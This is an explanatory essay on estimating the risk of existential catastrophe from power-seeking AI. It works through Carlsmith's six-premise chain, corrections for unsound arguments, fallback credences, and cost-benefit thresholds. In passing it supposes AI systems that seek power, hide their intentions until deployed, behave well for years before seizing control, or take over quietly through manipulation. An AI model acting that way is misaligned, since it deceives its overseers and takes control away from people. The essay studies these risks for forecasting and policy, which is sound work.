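The reader spends the first half hour sorting each of Yudkowsky's points under the Carlsmith premise it bears on. Point 1, on AI surpassing people, belongs with premise 1. Most of points 10 to 36 are about how hard it is to build safe systems, so they belong with premise 3, while the point about having a single try belongs with premise 5. The 43 points become reasons to raise or lower the six premises' probabilities, and they add no factors to the multiplication.

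The reader has time to check three premises. Checking Premise 1 takes only an hour, because events have largely tested it, and the reader settles on 95%.

The reader spends three and a half hours on Premise 3, which concerns how much harder safe systems are to build. The reader thinks there is about a 50% chance that today's methods would leave very capable AIs with goals that give them reason to take power. But under the premise, researchers have until 2070 to find better methods. Carlsmith also thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking could help a lot, and that a system would hide its intentions only under fairly specific conditions, such as caring about whether people deploy it. The reader chooses 40% for the premise.

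The reader spends three hours on premise 5, that $1 trillion of damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. Carlsmith gives some historical grounds for hope. Accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and people have mostly avoided human cloning. He also describes how such corrections could fail. AI abilities might grow too fast for laws to keep up. Safe systems might cost more or do less, putting careful developers at a disadvantage. And a dangerous system might behave well for years, until other failures had weakened human institutions enough to make a grab for power worthwhile. The reader assigns the premise a probability of 30%.

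The reader spends another hour on the reviews of Carlsmith's draft and adopts the reviewers' median answers for the premises they haven't checked: 80% for premise 2, 65% for premise 4 and 85% for premise 6. The product is:

95% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 30% × 85% = 5.0%

The reader's 5.0% matches Carlsmith's original figure only by coincidence, since the reader is more confident than he was about premise 1 and less confident about premises 5 and 6. Using the reviewers' medians for all six premises would have given 8.9%. The reader has an hour left to decide how far to trust the 5.0%.

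### If the analysis is unsound

The 5.0% is the probability of catastrophe if the six-premise analysis is a good guide to the question. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the analysis is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

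A sound analysis in this sense can have false premises, because the 5.0% already allows for each premise being false. It only has to be good enough for its estimate to be worth using. Ord and colleagues divide this into three requirements, and give examples of respected scientists and engineers failing each one:

- The background theory must be adequate. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.
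- The model must be adequate. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test left one reaction out of theirs, and the bomb was about two to four times as powerful as they had predicted.
- The calculations must be correct. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The theory behind Carlsmith's chain is that advanced AI will have goals and plans in roughly the sense that people do, and the reader gives this 85%. The model is the six premises. A comment on *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a workshop whose participants thought the $1 trillion step fit some kinds of takeover poorly, such as a quiet one that relied on manipulation and economic pressure. Assuming the theory is adequate, the reader gives the model 85% as well. The calculation is short, but short calculations can still go wrong, as when Zoellner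 confused odds with probability, so the reader gives it 97%. The chance that the whole analysis is sound is 85% × 85% × 97%, or about 70%.

For the unsound case, the reader falls back on their first guess of 10%. The result is:

5.0% × 70% + 10% × 30% = 6.5%

The correction is small here because the two estimates are close. Ord and colleagues designed the formula for much lower probabilities, where the correction can be much larger. Suppose a safety report gives a one in a billion chance of disaster. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the real probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. One physics laboratory had run a particle collider for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument that it was safe. They fixed the gap, and the estimated risk was still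 tiny.

Among the reviewers, this matters most for Thorstad, whose answer was 0.00002%. If there is a 1% chance that his analysis is unsound, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, the probability becomes 0.01%, 500 times higher.

In the formula, refuting an argument returns the reader to their fallback. If a frost warning turns out to come from a broken thermometer, frost is still as likely as it was before the warning, which in January may be quite likely. If someone proved Carlsmith's analysis worthless, P(A) would be zero, and this reader's credence would rise from 6.5% to the fallback of 10%, because the chain, with their inputs, gave a lower probability than their first guess.

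If researchers instead disproved a premise, for example by showing that safe systems will be just as easy to build as dangerous ones, the analysis could still be sound, but the product of its probabilities would be zero. The reader's estimate would then include only catastrophes that don't depend on that premise, such as an accidental release. Carlsmith says he would feel much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that any of his premises was false.

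### Where a fallback can come from

Ord and colleagues think the probability of disaster in the unsound case is usually even harder to estimate than the chance that the argument is sound. One option is to compare AI with something that has a track record. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* presents software that combines Carlsmith's chain with broader considerations, using weights that the user chooses. It suggests five comparisons:

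- new species, which often displace existing ones
- earlier predictions of human extinction, which may have underestimated how well people respond to warnings
- claims that one century is the most important in history
- long-range forecasts of society
- forecasts about transformative technologies, which often exaggerate their effects

The first comparison suggests a high fallback, but most of the others suggest a low one. Workshop participants recommended giving such considerations as much weight as the chain. Equal weights would raise this reader's result to 7.5%.

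Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no comparison of this kind can support a numerical estimate. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones. Nothing similar connects past inventions, or extinct animals, to superintelligent AI. That is a good reason to treat any fallback as a rough guess, but the reader can't avoid having one, because leaving out the second half of the formula is the same as setting the fallback to zero.

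Most people's fallback comes from experts, often without their noticing. Suppose this reader's 10% came from a half-remembered survey of AI researchers and from a chatbot that gave the same figure. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put one of that survey's questions to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk concludes that they probably echo what people have written. The chatbot's agreement therefore adds almost nothing to the survey, and the models' narrow range understates how much the researchers disagree.

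Even a single survey can lead to double counting, because many of the experts surveyed believe the argument that the fallback estimate is supposed to do without. If an expert thinks Carlsmith's analysis is 80% likely to be sound, and puts catastrophe at 12% if it is and 10% overall, the sound case contributes 9.6 of those ten percentage points. The other 0.4 points come from the 20% chance that the analysis is unsound, so the expert's credence in catastrophe in that case is only 2%. A reader who uses the 10% as a fallback is relying on a number that mostly comes from assuming the analysis is sound. Using 2% instead lowers the reader's result from 6.5% to 4.1%.

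Few experts publish a separate figure for the case where the analysis is unsound. A reader can still ask which other reasons for worry would remain in that case, and whether the experts' figure covers the same outcome. For instance, the survey question had no deadline, while Carlsmith's stops at 2070. This reader keeps the 10% but notes that it is one of the weakest inputs.

### Pessimistic and skeptical inputs

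The reader next reruns the chain with two other sets of answers that informed people might give. Both keep premise 1 at 95%. The last column of the table shows how the 5.0% changes if the reader alters only one of the six premises.

| Premise | Skeptical | Reader | Pessimistic | High ÷ low | Product if only this premise changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous systems become possible | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1 | 5.0% |
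| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 50% | 80% | 90% | 1.8 | 3.1% to 5.7% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 15% | 40% | 75% | 5 | 1.9% to 9.4% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 40% | 65% | 90% | 2.3 | 3.1% to 7.0% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 20% | 30% | 80% | 4 | 3.4% to 13.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 75% | 85% | 95% | 1.3 | 4.4% to 5.6% |
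| Product | 0.4% | 5.0% | 44% | 103 | |

None of the answers looks extreme, but the pessimist's product is about 100 times the skeptic's. Premise 3 contributes the most to that gap, a factor of five, and premise 5 a factor of four. Together they account for a factor of 20, while settling premise 6 would hardly narrow the gap.

Warning shots are a better use of another hour than premise 3, which looks like the obvious choice but has already had three and a half hours and would probably teach the reader less. Warning shots bear on both premise 4 and premise 5. The product would fall to 2.1% if both premises took their skeptical values and rise to 19% if both took their pessimistic values, a ninefold range. The reader could compare what other industries did after serious accidents with what AI companies did after the 2026 break-ins.

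The formula for unsound arguments narrows the range. With the same 70% and 10%, the skeptical inputs give 3.3% and the pessimistic ones give 34%. The fallback contributes three percentage points to each result, which is nearly all of the low estimate. A skeptic who doesn't share the fallback has no reason to accept 3.3% as a minimum.

The reader should therefore vary the last two inputs as well. Raising the chance of soundness from 50% to 90% lowers the central result only from 7.5% to 5.5%. Raising the fallback from 2% to 25%, the median at the 2026 summit on existential risk, increases the central result from 4.1% to 11%. Checking where the fallback came from takes a few minutes and can matter as much as hours spent on premise 3.

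### Reporting the result

A bare "6.5%" would tell other people very little. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that analysts of catastrophic AI risk disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers in them, and usually leave that uncertainty implicit in the discussion. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which borrows methods from established safety industries, asks assessors to record the evidence, reasoning and assumptions used in their estimates. This reader could do so in a few lines:

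> The estimated probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 is about 6.5%, though other reasonable inputs give 3% to 34%. Premises 1 (95%), 3 (40%) and 5 (30%) were checked. The estimate takes premises 2, 4 and 6 on trust from published reviews. It also takes on trust a 10% fallback that probably draws heavily on surveys. The estimate would rise after a serious AI accident that changed nothing, and fall if developers predicted the worst failures of several generations of models.

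The three checked numbers may be the most useful part for other people. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends separating what someone believes from their own assessment from what they believe after considering other people's views, and suggests that the first is usually more helpful to publish. If everyone published only the second, each person would be averaging opinions that already included everyone else's. Even the reader's 5.0% depends partly on other people's views, since it includes three of the reviewers' medians.

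The report should also state what the estimate leaves out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an analyst who ignores catastrophes outside the specified pathway must explicitly assume that their probability is zero. If the reader adds one percentage point to the chain for AI takeovers that don't fit the six premises, as Carlsmith would, the 6.5% becomes 7.2%.

A reader who gives each input as a range must choose whether to report the median or the mean of the results. Suppose two unrelated premises could each deserve either 10% or 90%, and both values are equally plausible. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* widened the uncertainty around Carlsmith's inputs, and the median fell from 5% to about 0.75% while the mean hardly moved.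 Wider uncertainty about the inputs doesn't make the risk lower, so the reader should report the mean, since a credence weights every case by its probability.

The average product is higher if the inputs tend to be high or low together. If the skeptical and pessimistic sets each have a 10% chance of being right and the central set has an 80% chance, the average product is 8.5% and the final credence is 8.9%. The reader's 6.5% is therefore probably a little low.

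### When the range is narrow enough to act on

A range from 3% to 34% is wide, but it is still useful for a decision if every value in it supports the same choice.

In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly apply this kind of reasoning to whether the risk can be ignored. Replying to a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, they argue that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they test many healthy people with mild chest pain to miss very few heart attacks.

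Price and Connelly estimate that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. They suggest this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could threaten the species. The reader's low estimate of 3.3% is 330,000 times that limit, and even the skeptical chain's 0.4% is about 40,000 times it. By this benchmark, the range is easily narrow enough to conclude that the risk shouldn't be ignored.

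The benchmark is less helpful for deciding what to do, because people accept the risk of flying for its benefits, and AI could have enormous benefits too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. In earlier work, the economist Charles Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates.

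Comparing costs and benefits shows how high the risk must be for a particular precaution to be worth buying. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Suppose a precaution would remove one hundredth of the risk, and assume for simplicity that the catastrophe would kill everyone. The precaution would then be worth $3,300 per person at a risk of 3.3% and $34,000 at 34%. If it costs $100 per person, it is worth buying anywhere in the reader's range. If it costs $10,000, it is worth buying only when the risk is above 10%. The reader's range includes risks above and below 10%, so more checking would be worthwhile.

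Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, does this calculation for a whole economy. If the risk of extinction over about a decade is 1%, and spending could in principle remove half of that risk, the optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP. If the risk is 0.5%, it is 8.3%. The optimal amount is zero mainly when the risk is low and spending would do little to reduce it. Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, so the percentages are much less certain than the general conclusion that a risk of around 1% can justify large costs.

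In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize this way of thinking by comparing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward would be infinite. Similarly, if extinction is bad enough, any probability above zero seems to justify any sacrifice. They add that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probabilities, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better.

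The objection is strong against arguments that depend on almost infinite stakes, but those aren't needed here. Jones reaches the main results without placing any value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think governments should use it instead of arguments about the far future, because those arguments would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Ord and colleagues add that baseless fears cancel out. For example, dropping a pencil is no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it.

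Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the numbers themselves is harder to answer. If the fallback should be 0.01% instead of 10%, the skeptical inputs give a final risk of 0.3%. The $100 precaution would still be worth buying, since it would save $300 per person, but it would not be worth $1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One commenter replied that if the estimates are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that either, and that policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

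### Auditing someone else's estimate

The table lists errors to look for in a published estimate, or in one's own.

| Error | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome changes partway through. | Some inputs concern extinction and others loss of power, or their deadlines differ. | Choose one outcome and date, and adjust or replace the inputs that don't match. |
| The author judges later premises as if the earlier ones were still in doubt. | Several late premises have probabilities close to the final total. | Imagine that the earlier premises have come true, then estimate again. |
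| The author leaves out other routes. | The final answer is exactly the product of the chain. | Add a figure for other routes, or state that it is zero. |
| A refuted argument counts as proof of safety. | Someone finds a flaw and concludes that the risk is zero. | Return to the fallback credence. |
| The same experts count twice. | One survey, or a chatbot repeating it, supports both the inputs and the fallback. | Ask what those experts would believe if the argument failed. |
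| The same doubt counts twice. | The author lowers every premise in case the whole analysis is wrong, then discounts the total for the same reason. | Judge the premises as if the analysis were sound, then discount once. |
| The median stands in for the credence. | The risk seems to fall as the inputs become less certain. | Report the mean, with the range beside it. |
| One shaky input drives the result. | Changing it within reason changes the decision. | Check that input next, or choose an action that works for all its plausible values. |
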